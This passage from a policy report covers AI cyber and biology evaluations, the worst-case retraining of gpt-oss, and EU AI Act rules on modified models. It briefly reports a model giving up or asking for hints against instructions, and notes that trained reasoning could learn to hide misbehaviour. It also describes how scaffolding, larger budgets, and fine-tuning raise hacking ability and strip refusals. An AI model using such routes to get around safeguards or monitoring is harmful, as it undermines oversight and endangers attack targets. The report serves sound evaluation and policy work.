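OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its most capable model for cybersecurity, yet the older GPT-5.2-thinking beat it in two categories and tied in the third. The older model may have been better at these challenges, or Irregular's scaffolding may have suited them better than Codex did. Both the model and the scaffolding changed, so the two explanations can't be separated using the figures alone. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, and Irregular had to tell it to continue, which suggests that the scaffolding was at least partly responsible.

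Irregular had also raised the limit on each run, from 50 turns per challenge for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 1,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex six months later. Success on the network challenges rose from 49% to 86%, but nobody can say how much of that came from a better model and how much from the extra turns.

GPT-5.3-Codex's results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's hardest test at the time, were much less alarming than its results on OpenAI's benchmarks. CyScenarioBench requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage operations and adapt when something goes wrong, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. Irregular tested Sol without the cybersecurity protections that customers encounter.

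For FrontierCyber, a newer benchmark of real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Irregular reported Sol's "best-harness" results, those from whichever scaffolding performed best. These results better indicate what a skilled attacker could get from the model, but a company's product with ordinary scaffolding probably won't do as well.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Sol had solved 19 of 197 in the earlier report, so its success rate rose from about 10% to 15% between two versions of the benchmark. Comparing Astra's new score with Sol's old one would therefore overstate the improvement.

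Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI, which rated Astra Critical partly because of expert-led assessments, reported working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both may be right, since they used different tests and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. But a firm comparing its own agent with the Critical definition would have to decide which standard to use.

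### The same model in different scaffolding

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan made the comparison that XBOW didn't. They tested several agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Five of the agents used GPT-5 with different scaffolding, and two of those five found nothing. They scored both agents and professionals by the difficulty and severity of the flaws they found.

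GPT-5 scored 19.4 in CyAgent, a fairly simple research scaffold, and 38.6 in Codex. In ARTEMIS, which the researchers built, it scored 53.2, nearly three times its CyAgent score. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that creates specialised sub-agents and another component that checks their findings. GPT-5 outscored none of the ten professionals when run in CyAgent, two in Codex and five in ARTEMIS.

ARTEMIS had an advantage partly because it kept working longer. Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of its work, while Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours. Only 55% of the findings ARTEMIS submitted with GPT-5 were valid. The study covered one network, and its authors had designed the winning scaffold, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

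The gain almost disappeared on Cybench, an ordinary benchmark made up of capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They hadn't expected a large gain, because ARTEMIS improves planning over long operations and each challenge involves a single machine. If the security company tested its agent only on such challenges, it might wrongly conclude that its software had added nothing.

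Scaffolding also affected refusals. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, but ARTEMIS, using the same underlying models, did not. A developer's refusal rate for its model may therefore not apply to a customer's agent, even if the customer never tried to weaken the refusals.

An agent can improve without a new model or an elaborate platform. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that a hypothetical attacker with eight hours on one H100 AI chip, or the equivalent, could improve an agent's result on a capture-the-flag benchmark by more than 40% relative to its starting point. They argue that a risk assessment should include what attackers could do to improve an agent within a given budget.

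### What a larger computing budget adds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with Irregular to measure the effect of longer runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

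Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, with a gain of a little over 5 points for each. The same model could therefore fall on either side of a threshold depending on how many tokens the tester allowed.

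*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Larger token budgets helped much less in software engineering, where going beyond the usual limits added about one percentage point or less. A firm with a coding product therefore can't assume that a larger token budget would improve its results as much.

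More computing doesn't help every model indefinitely. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported no plateau among seven models released up to February 2026. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models levelled off on a 32-step network attack before using 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

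McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of results at different budgets and comparing models only at equal budgets. The curve would also help a downstream firm, which could look up the result at the budget its product uses for each job. AISI cautions that it can't tell exactly how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffolding.

### XBOW after GPT-5

XBOW had early access to GPT-5.5 and published its results in April 2026. On a benchmark of real flaws in older versions of open-source applications, GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10% (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*). GPT-5.5 did better without an application's source code than GPT-5 did with it.

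These figures are inconsistent with the August ones, in which GPT-5 failed 21% of the time, presumably because XBOW had changed the benchmark or the scoring. Readers can compare models within each set of results, but they can't combine the two sets to track progress over time.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, May 2026) describes XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview, both in Claude Code and in XBOW's own agents. XBOW treated these as separate cases because tools and orchestration affect the outcome. Inside XBOW's agents, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. Removing its access to the live website hurt its results more than removing the source code. That result is better evidence about the platform than the 2025 comparison because the model stayed the same, but it shows the value of access to the target more than the value of XBOW's orchestration.

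XBOW also asked models to judge whether a command was safe to run without affecting a customer's site. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. XBOW had tuned its instructions for Haiku, so the comparison with Opus is fairer. Mythos Preview found more flaws than Opus but was worse at recognising commands that could do damage. The High and Critical thresholds don't cover this risk. XBOW handles it outside the engine, with a checker that examines every action and network controls that keep the agent within scope.

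Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 had become part of XBOW's product in June, and added that a powerful model is not a complete security system. XBOW has an obvious interest in saying so, but Lin and colleagues' results support the claim. The product still uses different models for different jobs. A customer could start with the highest rating among those models, but no single developer's rating covers what they can do together.

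### Few agent developers publish safety tests

Outsiders rarely see tests of finished agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

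Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them sent substantive comments. The Index also excludes specialised products, so an agent that only does penetration testing wouldn't qualify. Nothing in the Index suggests that such agents are better documented.

Staufer and colleagues say agents are hard to evaluate partly because control over them is divided. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI did not have XBOW's platform to test GPT-5 with, and XBOW did not have OpenAI's private tests.

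### What a downstream re-test would need

A useful re-test would begin by running an older model and a newer one, each in both plain public scaffolding and the company's own agent. XBOW's 2025 comparison covered two of these four combinations. Adding the other two would show how much the agent adds to each model, and whether it adds more to the newer one.

All four combinations should have the same budget, and the test should report results at several points within it, up to the level where they stop improving. This needn't be very expensive. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Testing all four combinations on 71 tasks, with five attempts at each, would take 1,420 runs, or roughly $14,200 in model fees. Staff, test networks and more expensive models could make the total several times higher.

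The tasks should include long operations on networks with active defences, because single challenges can miss what scaffolding adds. They should also use flaws that are unlikely to be in the models' training data. OpenAI built a set of 20 recent vulnerabilities for Astra because it worried that the public ones were in the model's training data. The company should set its pass mark before it sees any results, and explain how the mark relates to the definition of High, which contains no numbers.

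Because the model can refuse requests, the test should have two versions, one using the product as customers get it and one using a model that refuses less, which approved firms can get through Trusted Access for Cyber. The second version would show what the agent could do if someone got around the safeguards. Both should record every action outside the agreed scope, including harmless ones.

The company would have to repeat the work when it changed the underlying model or substantially changed its software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and that the next two models AISI reported on exceeded that trend. A re-test from the previous year would therefore provide little evidence of what an agent could do with this year's model.

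The security company could run most of this itself, but it would be grading its own product, and a high score would help sales. OpenAI has the relevant private benchmarks and versions of its models that rarely refuse, but it would need access to the company's agent. An outside tester such as Irregular could combine the agent with OpenAI's benchmarks and models under confidentiality agreements. AISI also has the expertise, though it may not have time for individual commercial products. A bank that buys the agent could ask for the results and use an isolated copy of its network to check that the agent stays within the areas the bank has authorized.

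## gpt-oss: testing an open model as if a user had retrained it

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger one fits on a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the insurer could run it in its own offices without sending the medical records in its claims files outside the building. The insurer would also have no account that OpenAI could suspend.

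That independence removes most of the measures that a capability threshold normally triggers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. Downloaded copies keep the refusals trained into the model, but people with the weights can often remove them easily. Security controls against theft, which OpenAI requires at High, would be pointless for weights that anyone can download. A High rating would therefore very probably have ruled out an open release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI needed to know whether someone else could later raise the model to High.

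### A simulated attacker with a large budget

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b and tested the result. Developers of open models had usually estimated a model's danger by measuring how often it refused unsafe requests. The researchers objected that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker would retrain it.

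They imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Besides a version that almost never refused, they made one specialised in biology and one in cybersecurity. They trained the biology version on specialist data and gave it practice using a web browser. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to hacking tools and a browser. They left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High in that field and they doubted fine-tuning would change this.

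The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Retrained gpt-oss and human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (biology) | About level | Above the 80th percentile, below the experts' consensus |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (biology) | o3 ahead | Below the median |
| TroubleshootingBench (biology) | o3 ahead | Below the 80th percentile |
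| Professional capture-the-flag | o3 ahead by 3 points | No baseline |
| Cyber range, without hints | Neither solved any scenario | No baseline, but the researchers expected a professional to solve them all |

Retraining improved the biology results substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing, but it hardly changed the cybersecurity results. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, and the retrained one left its browser unused 74% of the time. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

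OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The fact that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is only modest reassurance in biology. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High partly as a precaution, although GPT-5 was barely ahead of o3 on TroubleshootingBench. The same precaution would make at least as much sense for an open model, because other people will keep improving it and OpenAI can't add safeguards later.

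### How far a downstream firm can rely on the rating

Most ratings describe a model before customers change it, but OpenAI meant this one to cover later changes too. Suppose the insurer spends $5,000 on fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b with old claims letters. The simulated attacker had at least 200 times that budget and used it to make the model as dangerous as possible. If the attacker's training didn't raise the model to High, the claims letters almost certainly won't, so the insurer doesn't need to repeat the biology and cybersecurity tests.

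The attacker's budget is also close to the threshold for Microsoft's rule on fine-tuned models, which is a third of the original training compute. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. A third of that is 700,000 hours, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

The security company has much less reason to rely on the result. Its platform keeps track of long tasks, splits the work among agents and retries when one gives up, which might correct the faults that held the retrained model back. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolding and acknowledged that more elaborate kinds could do better. Their extra methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. None of those methods resembled ARTEMIS, the scaffold Lin and colleagues used to nearly triple GPT-5's score on a real network.

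The company may also have better data. OpenAI's training set was fairly small and contained no real vulnerabilities that were still unknown to software makers, while a penetration-testing firm may have years of findings from client work.

Wallace and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from their results, that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter an intruder who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system. OpenAI would not see these attempts, because the model is open.

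OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount of data taken from several biology datasets. This seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The researchers took this as a hint that an attacker might gain little by adding more biology data, but they also said that restoring the filtered documents could raise the model's ability.

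The tools and data for modifying gpt-oss will improve, even though its weights stay the same. An attacker in late 2026 can use much stronger models to write training examples and can choose from better scaffolding. The rating is OpenAI's estimate of what a capable attacker could do in August 2025, so it becomes less reliable each year.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI had METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and tests, and had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, added a new test of that skill using material that wasn't online, and stated more clearly what it assumed about attackers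 with few resources.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to run all the evaluations with stronger scaffolding, which picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of this and expected little from repeating all the evaluations. This reply is fairly convincing for biology, where taking the most common of many answers hadn't helped, but less so for cybersecurity, where scaffolding has mattered most in later studies.

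Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the biology threshold because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. This meant that gpt-oss fell short of High on one more test. But the model also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, so removing ProtocolQA probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

The third concerned people who use open and closed models together. If a closed model answered most of an attacker's questions but refused a few, the attacker might take those few to gpt-oss. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to measure what an attacker could do with both. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the test would reveal little. That is a good reason not to use those questions, but the risk remains unmeasured.

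### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A firm can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, became substantially less safe after being fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of harmless school mathematics problems. Training on harmful material reduced safety more.

Earlier work had found the same effect, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that it depends partly on which harmless examples a firm chooses. Training does more damage with some harmless examples because the model represents them internally in much the same way as harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* also cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, in which training on one narrow task led to misaligned behaviour well outside that task. The insurer could not easily tell by reading its old letters which ones would have such effects.

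The below-High rating still holds despite this problem, because OpenAI had already tested gpt-oss with its refusals removed. But if the insurer's claims assistant has become more willing to answer, it could give a distressed policyholder dangerous advice about medication, a harm that the High and Critical thresholds don't cover. The insurer should run the same set of unsafe requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers.

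Training methods that protect refusals, including the one *RefusalGuard* proposes, can make a model worse at its job. When the researchers trained a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on harmful material, the version with their protection scored 63.5% on the mathematics problems, compared with 72.5% for the version without it. For the two models trained only on mathematics, *RefusalGuard* reports that the method preserved safety much better and kept performance competitive.

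### Protections that developers must supply

OpenAI called its document a model card instead of its usual "system card" because other people would decide what systems to build around gpt-oss. In it, OpenAI warns that some developers and businesses will have to add safeguards to match those built into its API and products. The insurer would probably need to filter questions and answers on its public website, keep logs, and be able to block abusive visitors.

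The card's results also indicate where gpt-oss needs more protection than an API model. In one test, a user tries to make the model print "access granted" although the operator's instructions forbid it. The model o4-mini resisted 92% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78% and gpt-oss-20b 64%. Both gpt-oss models did about as well as o4-mini against a set of known tricks for getting around refusals, so their weakness is mainly in following the operator's instructions over the user's. An instruction to discuss only insurance claims would therefore be a poor safeguard by itself. OpenAI suggests developers can fine-tune the models to resist the attacks they encounter.

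The card also tells developers not to show users the model's written reasoning without filtering or summarising it. OpenAI didn't train that reasoning to look acceptable, because a model trained that way might learn to hide signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning can therefore contain false or offensive statements, but a developer can monitor it for those signs. The security company would find this monitoring useful for an agent that can run commands on a client's network.

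Both models also make things up. Without internet access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of short factual questions incorrectly and gpt-oss-20b 91%, compared with 75% for o4-mini. The insurer would have to give the model the text of each policy and check that the letters quote it correctly.

### When the other open models improve

Before the release, OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It compared the retrained model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most tests at least one of them came close. OpenAI gave this comparison extra weight because it could do so little once the model was released.

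The comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model. This probably exaggerated how much the model added, so it doesn't undermine the decision to release gpt-oss. But a firm building on one of the other three models can't use the results as a worst-case test of that model.

A bigger weakness is that each new release raises the baseline for the next comparison. If a developer considers a gain of three points on a dangerous-capability test too small to matter, ten releases, each three points better than the last, would add 30 points without any failing the comparison. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and urged developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

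Open models have since improved a great deal, at least in cybersecurity. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. By mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 was further behind on long simulated attacks, so the result doesn't establish that it meets OpenAI's definition of High, but OpenAI would have had difficulty ruling that out.

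The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models did so in about 20 of 41 cases. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

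For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead reduced offensive hacking ability before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This may be better than training the model to refuse, because no prompt can make a model use an ability it lacks. OpenAI's method could test whether retraining restores the ability.

The model still had considerable capability after the reduction. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open model had reached that level before, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Without a comparison with the model before Moonshot's changes, outsiders can't tell how much those changes achieved.

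A developer that asked OpenAI's second question about cybersecurity today would compare its model with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could release a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 and truthfully report that it had not advanced the open frontier.

There is less public evidence about biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work, the skill on which gpt-oss fell short. It also found that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months overall. If the gap is similar in biology, some open models may now pass the tests that kept gpt-oss below High. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cybersecurity results, so this needs to be tested directly.

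A firm choosing an open model needs more than ordinary benchmarks. Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model on 1 December for customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. It published scores for Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 on coding, science and office tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% to GPT-6 Astra's 71.2% on one public coding benchmark, but 58.6% to Astra's 80.8% on Amazon's private software tasks. Scores like these help a firm decide which model will do its work best. Before retraining one, the firm should also ask the developer how a deliberately retrained version did in biology and cybersecurity, how much the developer spent on the attempt, and what scaffolding it used.

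## Who answers for a modified model under EU and California law

A firm that retrains someone else's model can become legally responsible for the result. The EU and California decide when this happens mainly by how much computing went into training, and neither uses a capability rating. The insurer and the security company therefore have to work out their legal position separately from OpenAI's High and Critical ratings.

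The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, the products firms build with those models. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-5, the security company is the provider of the agent it builds on GPT-5, and the bank that runs the agent is a deployer.

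### What OpenAI must tell the firms that build on its models

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documentation. One describes how the provider trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this set. The other is for firms that build the model into their own systems, and the provider must offer it without being asked. According to a Commission question-and-answer page, it covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about the type and origin of the training data.

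Evaluation results appear only in the documentation for the AI Office. The security company is entitled to know what GPT-5 is for and how to connect to it, but has no clear right to see how it did on the cyber range or how many attempts the testers gave it. The company could argue that it needs those results, since the documentation for downstream firms must be good enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If OpenAI refused, the company could complain to the AI Office. In practice, OpenAI publishes much of this information in its system cards.

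A firm that builds on an open model may have no right to documentation. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model is classed as having systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably used less, since its 2.1 million chip-hours come to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. OpenAI published a detailed model card for gpt-oss, but another developer could release a similar model with much less documentation.

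Many specialised biological models are outside these rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a general-purpose model normally generates language, images or video and has used more than 10^23 FLOP in training. The guidelines exclude, for example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to simulate physical systems, because its range of tasks is too narrow. The Commission would probably treat a model that designs proteins the same way, however useful it might be to a malicious expert.

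### Where a capability threshold enters EU law

Article 55 also requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. A High rating doesn't determine whether a model is in this class. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

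A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class despite the computing power used. But the Commission won't accept that safeguards have removed the risk, because it regards a model with safeguards as still posing a risks that the provider has to manage. Microsoft's framework, by contrast, bases the final rating on the model with its safeguards in place.

Capability thresholds enter EU regulation through the Code of Practice, which a provider can sign to demonstrate that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models write a safety and security framework with measurable risk tiers and say what they will do when a model reaches each tier. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for this purpose. Each provider chooses where to set its tiers, so the EU has no common High level that would make OpenAI's and Google's ratings comparable.

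The Code does more to settle who is responsible within the provider. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. All four responsibilities fall within the provider, so the allocation doesn't help the security company and the bank decide which of them answers for an agent.

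Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, with their test results and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They publish summaries of the framework and the report only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercially sensitive details. A downstream firm can read any published summary but has no right to the full report.

### When a product becomes high-risk

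Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting CVs, scoring exams, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The insurer's assistant drafts letters about claims, so it probably isn't high-risk. An agent that only tests network security probably isn't either, even at a power station, because under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity aren't safety components.

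Article 25 can make a firm the provider of a high-risk system that it didn't originally build. This happens if the firm:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that firms need to anticipate such changes and that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. If the insurer bought its claims assistant ready-made and a manager started using it to set health premiums, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system without having retrained anything.

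A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer might exploit the vagueness of this test by adjusting a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning, then arguing that the change was too small to count, even if it had the same effect as fine-tuning.

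*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the original provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. But the original provider doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This agreement would be the best place for the insurer to ask for test results.

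The insurer would also have to use its own tests to state how accurate the pricing tool is. OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity ratings would not help with this.

A firm that remains a deployer has fewer duties. If the system is high-risk, the firm must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Some deployers, including those that use such systems to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they begin. For an ordinary claims assistant, the main requirement is that policyholders know they are talking to an AI. The system's provider must build in that notice, so an insurer that built the assistant itself is responsible for it.

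### The one-third rule

Article 25 covers systems, and the Act contains no equivalent test for models. One of its recitals mentions only that firms can fine-tune models into new ones. The European Commission set a test in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a downstream firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

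If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed one:

| What the firm knows | It becomes a provider if the modification uses more than |
|---|---|
| The original model's training compute | One third of that figure |
| Not the figure, but that the model has systemic risk | One third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Not the figure, and the model has no systemic risk | One third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

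Some older summaries give 3 × 10^21 FLOP instead. That is a third of 10^22, the value the Commission proposed for general-purpose models in its April 2025 consultation and later raised to 10^23. A firm that relied on the old figure would put the limit at about one-eleventh of its actual value, or about a thousandth if the model has systemic risk. Microsoft's rule for fine-tuned models uses the systemic-risk figure from the final version.

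Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of a model's parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. Someone who retrains a model usually leaves the number of parameters the same, so the rule comes close to asking whether the firm has used a third as much data as the original developer. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would have used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit for a modification is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute needed to train it on 5 trillion more tokens. If the insurer has a million old letters of 500 tokens each, training the model on all of them once takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the limit.

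The rule applies only to firms other than the original developer. When OpenAI retrains its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and OpenAI's existing duties continue. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it isn't always clear who modified the model. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, and OpenAI keeps control of them when customers fine-tune through its service. The insurer might therefore not count as a modifier if it used that service, but it would if it trained gpt-oss on its own machines.

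### What a firm takes on above the limit

For a model without systemic risk, the new provider must document only its own changes and new training data. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary for that data, and a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

The burden is much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit, or of learning that it will, and take on the Article 55 duties. The firm would have to evaluate a frontier model, which a small company may never have done, and it would have no right to the original developer's test results.

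The outcome can also depend on which computing is counted. For models with systemic risk, the total normally includes computing used to generate private training data, even data the firm discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the firm trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Computing used for testing doesn't count, nor does computing used to create a larger "parent" model whose outputs train a smaller one. These rules could matter to a firm that does as much further training as Cursor did for Composer 2, its coding model based on the open model Kimi K2.5.

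### Scaffolding and refusals

The security company's scaffolding uses no training compute, so it counts as zero modification under the one-third rule, even if it adds as much to the agent's ability as ARTEMIS added to GPT-5's. The company is still the provider of an AI system, but unless that system is high-risk, the Act requires the company to do very little about the added ability.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. The minimum budget in OpenAI's simulation of an attacker retraining gpt-oss was $1 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would not buy enough computing to reach the indicator for becoming a provider.

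A firm that deliberately removes refusals may still not be safe below the one-third limit. Under the guidelines, the legal test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only an indicator. Removing refusals arguably changes systemic risk a great deal. The Commission's question-and-answer page is less careful and suggests that firms become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. Neither document is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

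The European Commission chose computing power partly because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly and to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. It also thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. A relative limit treats small and large models alike, because the same amount of new data requires less computing on a small model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

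The rule is practical because a firm can do the calculation before training and needs no expertise in biology or hacking. These reasons explain why a large modification should count, but they don't show that a small one is harmless. The third reason also implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. If so, OpenAI is expected to consider customers' possible modifications below the limit in its risk assessment for a systemic-risk model. It can act on that assessment for an API model by monitoring customers or restricting fine-tuning, but a developer that has released a model's weights has few ways left to act.

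*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) identifies a more basic problem with the Act, which doesn't clearly define where a model ends and a system begins. If someone sells a model together with a search tool and a program that plans its work, it may be unclear which parts belong to the model. The answer affects what counts as a modification and who has the provider's duties.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

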